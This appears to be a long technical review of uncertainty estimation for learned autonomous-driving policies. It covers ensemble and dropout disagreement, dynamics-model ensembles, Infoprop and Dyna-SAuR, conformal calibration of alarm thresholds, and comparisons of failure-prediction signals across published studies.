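The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The networks received seven numbers, such as speed and distances to lane edges and obstacles, instead of camera images. After training, simulated drives began either below or above the doubt threshold.

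| Start of the drive | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

These large differences show that doubt helped predict failure. Part of the gap may have been easy to obtain, though, because some drives apparently began off the road. Starting positions ranged up to 6 metres either side of the median, and the two lanes were only 3 metres wide each. On 40 random obstacle layouts, the learned threshold was also close to the best value for separating free space from obstacles and off-road areas.

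In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and a policy trained by behaviour cloning had one collision and six road departures. Each policy drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing.

Such a threshold is the average of the doubts at takeovers, so unless the values are very skewed, an alarm set at that level would have missed about half of those takeovers. The calculation also leaves out the doubts during good driving, which determine the number of false alarms. Logging the doubts in both situations would let engineers choose a threshold by weighing missed takeovers against false alarms.

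### Disagreement in recent driving systems

By 2025, researchers were using EnsembleDAgger mainly as a baseline. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) introduced AIM, which replaces the ensemble's variance with a network that learns when the expert would intervene. The network is trained to output −1 for the expert's action in a state and +1 for the policy's action if the two differ too much. A second loss term passes high scores back to earlier moments, so the system can request help before the policy makes the mistake.

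In the driving simulator MetaDrive, each method could use 2,000 steps of help from an expert, a trained network with a success rate of 84 per cent. Policies trained with AIM succeeded on 82 per cent of test drives, compared with 60 per cent for EnsembleDAgger and 61 per cent for HG-DAgger. EnsembleDAgger requested help on 55 per cent of its training steps and AIM on 24 per cent, so AIM's training included far more of the consequences of the policy's own driving before the expert steps ran out. Without the forward-looking part of its loss, AIM's success rate fell to 57 per cent. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from anticipating errors, which the variance of the current actions is not designed to do.

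Cai and colleagues also plot two drives in which the variance was misleading. In one, it stayed below the threshold when the car in front turned suddenly and the expert would have intervened. In the other, it rose above the threshold on a bend that the policy could already handle. Two drives are too few to show how common such errors are. AIM's network, which is trained to predict interventions, may also fail on inputs unlike its training data.

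Other recent systems still use disagreement but need less computation. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses five dropout passes only in training, and the trained policy drives with a single pass. During training, it adds the standard deviation of the predicted future reward to the mutual information of the actions and uses the sum to shape the rewards. This sum has the same weakness as adding degrees to throttle, because the standard deviation is in units of reward and the mutual information is in nats.

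The output branches in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* share one encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. The encoder runs once per input, so adding a branch takes much less computation than adding a network. The paper measures disagreement with both the variance across branches and the average distance between the reward distributions that pairs of branches predict.

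### Cost and the number of members

An ensemble of M networks takes roughly M times as much training, memory and computation as a single network. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on a diffusion planner for driving, gives this as the drawback of an earlier ensemble method.

Measuring disagreement between small networks can require only modest compute. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, timed steering networks of about 4.7 megabytes each on an ordinary desktop processor.

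| Method | Milliseconds per image | Milliseconds per run of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 | 0.35 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 | 0.43 |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 | 0.37 |

Dividing the time by the number of passes gives a similar time per pass for each method, so dropout was slower than the small ensemble only because it used more passes. Dropout requires less training and memory (635 megabytes, against 1.37 gigabytes for the 50 networks), but it saves no time while driving unless a few passes are enough.

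An ensemble of large planners would be slow for a moving car. Five networks like EnDfuser, running one after another on the graphics card used in its tests, would process fewer than six frames a second. Engineers could still run the full ensemble offline to choose training data, since a delay does no harm there.

The number of members an ensemble needs depends on how bad it is to miss a disagreement. Suppose the outputs of all plausible networks are normally distributed, and an engineer estimates their standard deviation from M members, dividing by M − 1. With two members, the estimate has a 38 per cent chance of being less than half the true value. With five members, the chance is 9 per cent, and with ten it is about 1 per cent. Driving past the same spot repeatedly does not improve the estimate, because the outputs come from the same few networks every time.

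In experiments by Grewal and colleagues, increasing the ensemble from 5 to 50 networks raised the average failure-prediction score from 90 to 94 out of 100, mostly by reducing false alarms. Five networks is a sensible starting point, and ten is safer where missing a disagreement would have serious consequences.

Kendall and Gal raise a more basic doubt about whether the extra computation is worthwhile. They argue that with very large datasets, epistemic uncertainty mostly disappears and modelling the noise is more effective. This is plausible for an ordinary stretch of motorway in a fleet's recordings. But they also point out that noise estimates alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data, and an ensemble is most useful for those inputs.

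### When every member is wrong

Suppose roadworks have shifted a lane, and temporary yellow lines mark the new route. Five networks trained only on white lines follow the old white lines and steer at 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.0°, 2.0° and 2.1°, while the correct angle is 8°. Their epistemic standard deviation is 0.06°, lower than in scene A, even though all of them are wrong by about 6°.

Each network's answer is the sum a + b + eₘ, where a is the correct angle, b is an error that all the networks share and eₘ is the error particular to network m. The variance of the answers depends only on the eₘ, because a and b are the same for every network. Adding networks improves the estimate of the spread of eₘ but does not reveal b. Shared error also limits, in theory, how well ignorance can be separated from noise.

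The members are likely to share errors because they learn from the same recordings, including any mistakes and habits of the expert, and usually have the same architecture and loss. If speed always predicted braking in the data, all of them could learn to rely on it. They also lack the same information. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) gives an example with networks that predict the car's next observation. These networks may agree despite uncertainty about a hidden vehicle if what the car can see is easy to predict.

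Branches on a shared encoder have even more in common than separate networks do. If the encoder turns a snowy road and a dry one into the same internal values, every branch receives the same input for both, so the branches disagree exactly as much on the snowy road as on the dry one. The same happens with dropout if it is applied only after the encoder.

Different architectures, sensors or training recordings can make shared errors less likely, although each member may be weaker if it is trained on less data. Engineers can also look for shared errors in recordings they kept out of training. They find the moments when the ensemble's average steering was far from the expert's and count how many had an epistemic standard deviation below the alarm threshold. Someone has to review the counted moments, because in some of them the ensemble's steering will be a legitimate alternative to the expert's.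 The rest are errors the alarm would have missed.

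## Estimating ignorance with a model that predicts what happens next

Driving networks can output the same action even if their training data has no examples of how that action affects the car. To measure uncertainty about an action's effects, engineers can instead train an ensemble of dynamics models, which predict the car's next state, and measure how much their predictions differ.

### Disagreement about the next state

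Each of N dynamics models receives the current state s and a candidate action a, and predicts a next state ŝᵢ. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* measures disagreement as the average squared distance between pairs of predictions:

u(s, a) = (2 / (N(N − 1))) Σ ‖ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of models, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences in each component of the state, such as position and speed. The result is exactly twice the sample variance of the predictions, summed over the components. It therefore has the same problem with units as adding steering to throttle. The paper does not scale the components and acknowledges that those with large values, such as speeds, can dominate the result.

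Suppose a car approaches a flooded dip at 12 metres per second. The road is straight and clear, so five driving networks all steer within 0.1° of straight ahead and hold the throttle steady. Five dynamics models trained on dry and damp roads predict speeds of 11.5, 10, 8.5, 7 and 5.5 metres per second one second later. The standard deviation of these speeds is 2.4 metres per second, and u is 11.25. An alarm based on steering or throttle would not go off, but one based on the dynamics models could go off before the car reached the water, provided the models' input shows the water.

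The driving networks can also disagree when the dynamics models agree. Suppose five driving networks trained without any examples of toll plazas approach one. They steer at −6°, −3°, 0°, 3° and 6°, towards different open booths, with a standard deviation of 4.7°. The tarmac is dry and the car is moving slowly, so the dynamics models agree to within a few centimetres about where each angle would take it. The driving networks' training hasn't covered which angle to choose, but the result of each is predictable. A planner could check the five predicted paths against the barriers and choose a clear one. This check is essential because the dynamics models would agree just as closely about a path that ends in a barrier.

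The spread of steering values is one number per scene, whereas u(s, a) has a value for every action in the scene, including actions that no driving network has output. At the flooded dip, the models' predictions might differ by 2.4 metres per second if the car holds its throttle and by only 0.4 if it brakes before the water. A planner can use these values to choose the more predictable action. But emergency braking is rare in ordinary recordings, so the models may disagree about it too, and a planner that always avoids disagreement could reject the one action that would prevent a crash.

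### Several steps ahead

To look further ahead, engineers feed each model's predicted state back into it together with the next planned action. They can compare the predicted paths after any number of steps, or add up the disagreement at each step. Small differences grow quickly. If two models' predicted accelerations differ by 0.5 m/s², their predicted positions differ by 6 centimetres after half a second, 1 metre after two seconds and 4 metres after four. A fixed threshold would therefore flag almost every long prediction. Engineers can instead compare the disagreement at each horizon with its usual value at that horizon in the training data.

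### Correcting for noisy traffic

In dense traffic, nobody can predict exactly where the car ahead will be in two seconds. If each dynamics model outputs one randomly sampled future, two models that agree will still produce different futures, and the difference will raise u even though it comes from the traffic's randomness and not from ignorance. Some common scores have a similar flaw. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists two, the largest noise that any model predicts and a total ensemble variance that includes the noise. If five models all predict that the gap ahead will be 20 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, both scores are high even though the models agree completely.

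The correction is to have each model predict a distribution and to count only the disagreement between distributions. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe one such measure, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each model's distribution pₘ and the average p̄ of all M distributions:

D = (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and it is zero if they are identical. D is the same quantity as the mutual information used for steering classes. In the 20-metre gap example, D is zero.

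Measures of this kind express disagreement between models relative to the noise. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). If two models differ by half a metre about the gap ahead, the divergence is 12.5 nats when σ is 0.1 metres and 0.125 nats when σ is 1 metre. This helps to show whether the difference is large compared with the noise, but half a metre matters as much for avoiding a collision in dense traffic as on an empty road. The variance of the predicted means, a term in the law of total variance, also excludes the noise but keeps the disagreement in physical units.

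### Training a policy to avoid uncertain predictions

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) describe an early application to driving in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*. They wanted to train a policy from recorded traffic, without letting it drive during training. Their data came from cameras above a stretch of Interstate 80 in California, which recorded 5,596 vehicle paths in 45 minutes. The state was a small overhead image of the lanes and nearby cars, plus the car's own position and velocity.

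They first trained one dynamics model and then fixed its weights. To train the policy, they let it drive inside the model's predictions for several steps and adjusted it to minimise

Σ (C + λU)

over those steps. C is a cost for getting close to other cars or overlapping lane markings, U is the model's uncertainty, and λ was 0.5. They computed U with Monte Carlo dropout instead of separate models, adding up the variances of all the outputs. Their model also has a random input z, which represents whatever the state and action do not determine, such as another driver's decision. Every dropout pass used the same value of z, so the randomness of traffic did not add to the spread. They then subtracted the average uncertainty at the same horizon in the training data, divided by its usual spread and set negative results to zero, so that only unusually high uncertainty counted.

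In the test, the policy drove one car among recorded traffic. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| Policy | Average distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in a deterministic dynamics model, no uncertainty penalty | 11.9 m | 0% |
| Trained to copy one recorded action at a time | 73.8 m | 7.3% |
| Constant speed and direction | 87.3 m | 16.2% |
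| Trained in the deterministic model to copy recorded paths | 157.4 m | 63.7% |
| Trained in the deterministic model with the uncertainty penalty | 162.4 m | 69.1% |
| Trained in the best model with random input z, with the penalty | 171.2 m | 74.8% |
| Recorded human drivers | 209.4 m | 100% |

Without the penalty, training found actions for which the model wrongly predicted a good outcome. In one comparison, the policy trained without the penalty had a lower predicted cost than the one trained with it (0.05 against 0.13), but its uncertainty score was 1,081 against 0.4, and it crashed on every drive. A policy optimised against a learned model tends to exploit such errors, so it needs an uncertainty signal more than a policy that only copies drivers does.

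The uncertainty penalty raised the success rate from 0 to 69 per cent, but copying recorded paths over several steps without the penalty reached 64 per cent in the same deterministic model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the policy near recorded states for several steps, which either method can do. The penalty's advantage is that it does not require the recorded drivers to be experts. Henaff and colleagues used U in training and did not test whether it rises before a crash, so the results don't show how well it would work as an alarm. A success rate of 75 per cent is far below the human drivers', though the other cars in the test replayed their recorded paths and did not try to avoid the controlled car.

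### Infoprop and Dyna-SAuR

When engineers simulate a long drive with an ensemble of dynamics models, they commonly pick one member at random for each step. The simulated states then vary both because the environment is noisy and because the members disagree, so the simulation looks more random than reality. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) introduced Infoprop in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* to separate the two sources of variation.

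At each step, Infoprop combines the members' predictions into one estimate of the environment's noise, with variance n², and computes the variance d² of the members' means around the combined mean. It then draws a sample from the ensemble and calculates how precisely that sample identifies what the real environment would have done. For one component of the state, the variance that remains is

r² = n²d² / (n² + d²)

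If the members agree, d and r are both zero. With n = 1 metre and d = 0.5 metres, r is 0.45 metres. The ignorance score is the entropy of this remaining uncertainty. The simulation continues from a state drawn from the remaining distribution, which removes the randomness that disagreement would add.

Infoprop ends a simulated path when the score for a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of scores on the training data, which suggests that the state is unfamiliar. It also ends the path when the sum of the scores along it exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile, which suggests that small errors have accumulated. On a simulated one-legged robot, this allowed useful predictions of up to 100 steps, while two earlier methods stopped after about 10. Training was unstable on a simulated humanoid, which the researchers attribute mainly to how the policy learned from the simulated data.

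Since r can never exceed n, members that each predict very little noise will get a low score even if they disagree widely. With n = 0.1 metres and d = 2 metres, r is about 0.1 metres, compared with 0.45 metres in the example above, although the members are four times as far apart. This could happen on an empty icy road, where each member might confidently predict a different slide. A separate limit on d would catch this case.

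*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which uses Infoprop to reduce accidents during training. Dyna-SAuR learns a control policy and a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest one it classes as safe. The filter learns entirely in simulations run by an ensemble of seven dynamics models. In these simulations, entering a state where the one-step score is too high counts as a failure, as falling over does. Exceeding the limit on accumulated uncertainty only ends the simulated path, because it means the prediction is too long to trust, not that the action was bad. The filtered policy then acts in the real task, the new data improve the models, and the filter allows the policy to act in a larger region.

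Eisele and colleagues tested the system on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated two-legged walker. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, and at most one failure per run on the cart. To check whether low uncertainty meant accurate prediction, they compared the models' predictions with the true next states for 32 actions at each of 6,561 points on two slices of the cart's state space. Every prediction that the system classed as certain had an error below 0.01. The models were also accurate in a much larger region that the system classed as uncertain, so the signal was safe but overcautious.

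Applying this to a car would be harder than the drop in failures suggests. The walker needed 4 million steps of initial data, and the failure counts exclude that phase. A controller collected the data, with random actions replacing its own at every second step to cover many possible actions. Nobody can drive a car like that on a public road, and recordings of good drivers contain few bad actions. The models would then disagree about most emergency manoeuvres, and a filter trained in the same way would forbid them. A simulator or a test track could supply the missing actions. There is some evidence from real hardware. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a small balancing robot on wheels that used Infoprop and learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world data.

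### Guidance when other cars are hidden

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* tests dynamics disagreement on a simulated motorway. A teacher policy sees all nearby vehicles, while the student policy that will do the driving gets noisy observations with some vehicles missing. A coefficient between 0.01 and 0.5 controls how strongly training pulls the student towards the teacher's actions. Five small dynamics models predict the student's next observation, and the coefficient rises when their predictions disagree, which is meant to give the student more guidance where its epistemic uncertainty is higher.

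In the hardest setting, each vehicle had a 50 per cent chance of being hidden at any given step. The table shows the average score over three training runs. The score rewards speed and lane-keeping and penalises collisions.

| Strength of guidance | Average score |
|---|---|
| Falls steadily according to a fixed schedule | 116.5 |
| Constant at 0.1 | 105.6 |
| Constant at 0.01 | 96.2 |
| Follows the models' disagreement | 89.2 |
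| No guidance | 75.2 |

The worst run with the fixed schedule scored 103.3, higher than the best run that used disagreement (98.8). With fewer hidden vehicles, guidance based on disagreement slightly outscored a constant 0.01, by 138.8 to 138.2 and by 126.6 to 121.7. Those disagreement results come from single training runs, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The disagreement method failed because the models soon made similar predictions. In one run with half the vehicles hidden, the coefficient stayed noticeably above its minimum for only 2,800 of 50,000 training steps. A hidden vehicle appears as zeros in both the input and the observation to be predicted, so the models could predict those values without learning anything about the vehicle. The paper calls this "observability blindness". It proposes training the models to predict the full state, including the hidden vehicles,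 but does not test this.

That change may not be enough, because most of the uncertainty about a hidden vehicle is aleatoric, as with the pedestrian behind the parked van. As models trained with squared error converged on the vehicle's average position, their disagreement would fall again, so they would also need to predict a variance. The student could then get more help when either the disagreement or the predicted variance is high.

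### Uncertainty about the expected return

Uncertainty can also be measured in the return, the total future reward expected under a reinforcement-learning policy. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained ten networks that each predict a whole distribution of returns for every action. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the average of the ten distributions, and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the ten mean returns. If either exceeds its threshold, a simulated lorry stops before the junction where possible.

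At a junction with dense traffic and blocked views, the lorry without uncertainty thresholds collided in 0.9 per cent of drives and took 32 seconds on average to cross. A threshold on aleatoric uncertainty reduced collisions to 0.3 per cent. Adding a threshold on epistemic uncertainty reduced them to zero, but crossing then took 49 seconds. In another test, other cars drove at up to 25 metres per second, compared with at most 15 in training. A related version that measured only epistemic uncertainty avoided almost all collisions when its threshold was low enough, but it ran out of time more often.

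Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, used an ensemble of return distributions on a real one-tenth-scale off-road car. The car learned to choose actions that maximised the average return over the worst outcomes in the pooled distribution. Disagreement between the networks lowers this average. Suppose one network predicts a return of 100 and another predicts 0, both with certainty. Averaging the worst half of each prediction separately gives 50, but the worst half of the pooled distribution is 0. The car reached speeds more than 10 per cent higher and had fewer than half as many failures during training. The method combines the two kinds of uncertainty into one objective, which suits a cautious driver but doesn't help an engineer decide whether to collect more data.

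Return-based uncertainty excludes differences between futures that earn the same reward, so it focuses on what matters for the task. It depends on the reward engineers chose, and policies trained only by imitation have no return estimate.

### Cost and long predictions

Dynamics models require additional computation. Scoring 20 candidate actions over 10 steps with five models takes 1,000 network runs per decision. At 0.4 milliseconds per run, roughly what Grewal and colleagues measured for small steering networks, this would take 0.4 seconds if the models ran one at a time. Scoring only the chosen action takes 50 runs, or 20 milliseconds, and engineers can run the models in parallel. They can also use the dynamics models only in training, as Henaff and colleagues did, so the car runs only the policy. In the guidance study, five very small models added about 25 per cent to the training time,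 but models that predict camera images would add far more.

Long predictions are a more serious difficulty because error can grow without disagreement growing. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studied a widely used type of dynamics model that compresses camera images into internal values and predicts how those values change. Disagreement worked as a measure of local uncertainty but did not reliably reflect the error accumulated over long predictions. The predicted states drifted towards regions with plenty of training data, where disagreement fell even as the predictions became less accurate. A driving model of this type might start by predicting a skid and end by predicting an ordinary drive along the lane. Adding up the uncertainty at each step, as Infoprop does, would not help much if the later steps all looked certain.

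Engineers can test for this with recorded drives by starting a prediction from a recorded state, applying the recorded actions and comparing the prediction error with the disagreement at every horizon. The longest horizon at which the two still rise together is a reasonable limit for using the signal. The test covers only the kinds of situation in the recordings, so a shorter horizon is safer on unfamiliar roads.

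### Irrelevant details and shared errors

Dynamics models can disagree about things that have no effect on safety. The overhead image that Henaff and colleagues used contains 8,424 values, while the car's position and velocity take up four. They rescaled the uncertainty so that the image would not outweigh the rest, but disagreement about a distant car still counts as much as the same disagreement about the car in front. An alternative is to calculate a quantity that matters for safety, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, from each model's prediction and measure the spread of the results. Five models that disagree about a car three lanes away would then give a low uncertainty if they agree about the nearest one. However, this may miss dangers that the chosen quantity doesn't include, such as a load about to fall from a lorry.

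Dynamics models, like driving networks, can agree and still be wrong. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls one cause "model inadequacy", meaning that even the best weights for a given type of network predict inaccurately. With more data, the models agree on those weights, but their predictions remain inaccurate. Infoprop does not protect against this because it explicitly assumes that the ensemble has no substantial shared bias in the region where it is used.

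The predicted noise can give some warning of errors, since it also tends to be large where a network fits the data badly. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* found that the predicted variance detects errors from model inadequacy that methods based on uncertain weights miss, and suggests using both. This is a reason to keep some of the noise in a score used for an alarm, even though it would mislead someone choosing training data. The predicted noise may still be low on an entirely new kind of road, because it only reflects errors that the training data exposed.

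Dynamics models have an advantage over driving networks because the car can check their predictions without an expert. If all five models predict that braking will decelerate the car at 6 m/s² and the sensors measure 2 m/s², the models are wrong, however closely they agree. The car can detect this error only after it starts braking, but it can then slow down earlier for the next bend.

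## Testing the signals against each other

The output standard deviation, ensemble disagreement and disagreement among dynamics models can rank the same moments of a drive differently. To choose between them, an engineer can compute all three on the same drives and see which best predicted the failures. Few published studies make this comparison. Most compare a new signal with a few others but leave out the output standard deviation, so they offer only indirect evidence about it.

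### What counts as a failure

The result of a test depends on the definition of failure. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts a detector as correct if it raises a warning at any point in a failed run, or raises none in a successful run. This works for a robot arm whose task has a clear end. But a drive can last an hour, and a warning in the first minute doesn't help with a collision in the last. Driving studies therefore tend to label moments instead of whole drives. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, label a moment as positive if a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route follows within two seconds.

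Agia also separates erratic behaviour, which a monitor must catch quickly, from failures in which the robot behaves consistently but makes no progress. A driving policy can fail in either way, for example by swerving or by waiting indefinitely behind a parked van. The standard deviation of its outputs might rise before a swerve, but a waiting car may output zero throttle every time, which gives a standard deviation of zero. Reporting the two kinds of failure separately is useful because a signal that is good at detecting one may be useless for the other.

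All the signals should come from the same policy on the same drives. If each signal has its own network, differences in driving skill get mixed up with differences between the signals. The comparison should also include measures that need almost no computation, such as the car's speed, the size of the steering command and the standard deviation of the last few commands, because a complicated signal that can't beat these is not worth its computing time.

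### Conformal calibration

A signal needs a threshold to trigger an alarm. Engineers usually have many successful drives and few failures, so they often set the threshold from the successes alone. Conformal calibration does this and limits the rate of false alarms without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. Its simplest form has four steps.

1. Collect M successful drives that played no part in training the signal.
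2. Record the highest score that the signal reached in each drive.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful drive.
4. Sort the M highest scores from low to high. The threshold is the score in position k, where k is (M + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.

If a new successful drive takes place under the same conditions as the others, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the M + 1 positions among theirs. It exceeds the threshold only in the top M + 1 − k positions, so the chance of a false alarm is at most (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1), which is no more than δ. With 50 drives and a δ of 10 per cent, k is 46 and the chance is at most 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. With ten drives, the threshold is the highest score of all and the chance is at most 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. A limit stricter than 9.1 per cent requires more than ten drives, and a limit of 1 per cent requires at least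 99.

The guarantee would hold even for a signal made of random numbers, because it concerns only successful drives. Measuring how many failures the alarm catches requires recorded failures.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, calibrated several failure signals for robot arms on successful runs in familiar settings. In simulation, the thresholds still worked after a camera had moved by 10 centimetres. On a real two-armed robot that had to fold a crumpled towel or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour, most of the signals did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Recalibrating on successes from the changed setting helped. Similarly, a car with thresholds set in summer might raise constant false alarms on the first snowy day, even while driving well.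 That may be tolerable, but the false-alarm rate measured in summer would no longer apply.

The false-alarm rate δ applies to a whole drive rather than to each moment. If drives last half an hour and δ is 5 per cent, about one drive in 20 has a false alarm, or one for every ten hours on the road. For a policy that runs 20 times a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per moment would flag 3,600 moments an hour.

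Xu and colleagues vary the threshold with the time since the start of the run, because a robot's scores rise and fall as it passes through the stages of its task. This makes less sense for a car, which may be on a motorway 40 seconds into one drive and at a junction 40 seconds into the next. A constant threshold, or a separate one for each range of speeds, seems more suitable.

### Windows, false-alarm rates and warning time

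Single scores are noisy, so most monitors combine several. Suppose a signal is normally 1, the threshold is 3, and the policy runs 20 times a second. If the signal jumps to 6 for one step, an alarm based on single scores goes off, but the average over ten steps reaches only 1.5. If the signal rises to 6 and stays there, the average passes 3 after five steps, so averaging delays the alarm by about a quarter of a second, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 7 metres. The engineer should therefore average over as few steps as the noise allows, and should choose that number using different drives from those in the final comparison.

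Comparing signals at different false-alarm rates can be misleading. If one signal catches 80 per cent of failures and flags 10 per cent of ordinary moments, while another catches 60 per cent and flags 1 per cent, we can't tell from those figures alone which is better. The engineer has to adjust the thresholds until both signals flag the same share of ordinary moments, then compare the share of failures each catches. The AUC avoids this problem by summarising performance across all thresholds, but most of those thresholds would produce far too many false alarms for a car.

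The comparison should also include the warning time. Liang and colleagues average the time between the first alert and the failure, counting a missed failure as zero seconds. This penalises both late alerts and misses, but a signal that catches every failure 0.7 seconds ahead scores the same as one that catches half of them 1.4 seconds ahead. At 30 miles per hour, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.2 seconds to stop, and 0.7 seconds of braking only slows it to about 21 miles per hour. It is more informative to decide how much time the driver or the brakes need and report the share of failures caught at least that far ahead.

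### Simply slowing down

An alarm that makes the car brake may reduce collisions even if it goes off at random. EnDfuser's braking rule improved the driving score only about as much as driving slightly slower everywhere did. The main score in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* counts a drive as successful only if the car reaches its destination without a collision, because an overly cautious policy can avoid collisions by slowing down or staying away from contested paths, but then often fails to arrive.

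Two control experiments can show whether the alarm prevents failures because of when it slows the car or only because it slows the car at all. In one, the engineer turns the alarm off and lowers the speed everywhere until each route takes as long as it did with the alarm on. In the other, the car brakes as often and for as long as it does with the real alarm, but at random moments. If the real alarm prevents no more failures than either control, it contains no useful information about when to slow down.

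### An early comparison with dropout

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, from 2018, is one of the first attempts to test such signals on a driving network and is now mainly of historical interest. It used two steering networks in a simple simulator. One predicted an angle, and the other chose among 200 classes of angle. The experimenters took 200 images, drew a straight line from the car at the predicted angle, and labelled the angle unsafe if the line left the road within about three seconds of travel. The steering variance of the first network had an AUC of 0.64 for finding unsafe angles, and the mutual information of the second had an AUC of 0.77.

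This result doesn't cleanly show that epistemic uncertainty beats the standard deviation, because the networks differed in more than their uncertainty measure. The regression network crashed about twice a lap and the classification network at most once, so they probably made different errors for the signals to detect. The variance was itself an epistemic estimate, since it came from dropout passes, with an added constant that does not affect the ranking. No network in the study predicted its own σ. The sample was also small. If a quarter of the images were unsafe, each AUC would have a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, and the gap of 0.13 would be only about twice its standard error.

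A comparison within the classification network is more useful. Mutual information did better there than entropy and the variation ratio, which both include noise as well as disagreement between dropout passes. All three measures came from the same passes on the same images, so differences in driving can't explain the result.

The experimenters then let the networks drive until they crashed. The most informative time was three seconds before a crash, when a threshold on mutual information caught 73 per cent of crashes but also wrongly flagged 28 per cent of ordinary moments. The simulator supplied about 6 frames a second, or 21,600 an hour, so this threshold would raise roughly 6,000 false flags an hour. Many would be consecutive, but the alarm would still be falsely on for about 17 minutes of every hour.

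In the first five crashes, the signal first crossed its threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before the crash. This is weak evidence of early warning, because a signal that flags more than a quarter of ordinary frames is likely to cross its threshold in almost any stretch of that length. The study gives no crash-prediction rates for the steering variance, so it doesn't show which signal would have given better warning on the road.

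### Ensembles, unfamiliar images and attention maps

Grewal and colleagues ran a much larger test in the same simulator. Their steering networks learned from over 32,000 images recorded in sunshine. In the test drives, the car left the track 265 times, and these failures fall into three groups. The first group occurred in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and the second in milder rain, fog or snow. The third occurred in sunny weather, with a driving network that earlier researchers had made faulty by deliberately introducing bugs into its training.

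The study compared the steering variance of ensembles and of dropout with two existing monitors. SelfOracle scores each camera image by an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the steering.

Grewal and colleagues set thresholds by fitting a gamma distribution to the scores from normal drives and using a high percentile of that distribution. This takes less data than conformal calibration but relies on the distribution fitting the scores well. The strictest threshold in the study was set at a level expected to be exceeded once in 100,000 windows of normal driving. With one-second windows, it would take about 28 hours to observe one such event.

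The table gives results averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before the failures. Precision (P) is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of failures caught. F₃, on a scale from 0 to 100, combines the two as 10PR/(9P + R), which gives recall much more weight.

| Signal | F₃, extreme weather | F₃, milder weather | F₃, faulty networks | F₃, average | Precision | Recall |
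|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78% | 94% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37% | 92% |
| Autoencoder | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60% | 79% |
| Attention maps | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24% | 88% |

The ensembles did best overall. Dropout caught nearly as many failures, but almost two-thirds of its alarms were false, and increasing the number of passes from 64 to 128 barely changed its score (73 and 74). The autoencoder beat the ensemble of five in extreme weather, where the images look strange. As expected, it did badly on the faulty networks, because it evaluates only the images, and a sunny road looks normal however badly the car is steering.

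The ensemble's success with the faulty networks came on recordings from earlier work. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks to score the recorded images, so their ensemble was not the policy that failed. Its members probably disagreed because the faulty network had steered the car into unusual positions. This is useful for a separate monitor to detect, but it doesn't show that a faulty policy's own spread would have risen.

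F₃ also gives little weight to false alarms. In extreme weather, the ensemble of five scored 87 although only 42 per cent of its alarms were correct. Each method used the threshold that gave it the best result, so the false-alarm rates also differed. The false alarms came from only three simulated drives in normal conditions. An alarm that never goes off in 100 ordinary windows could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3 per cent. Every method would have lower precision on real roads, where failures are much rarer than in this test.

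The ensemble of 50 still scored 84 three seconds before a failure, compared with 99 at two seconds and 100 at one. According to an earlier study that Grewal and colleagues cite, three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour in this simulator.

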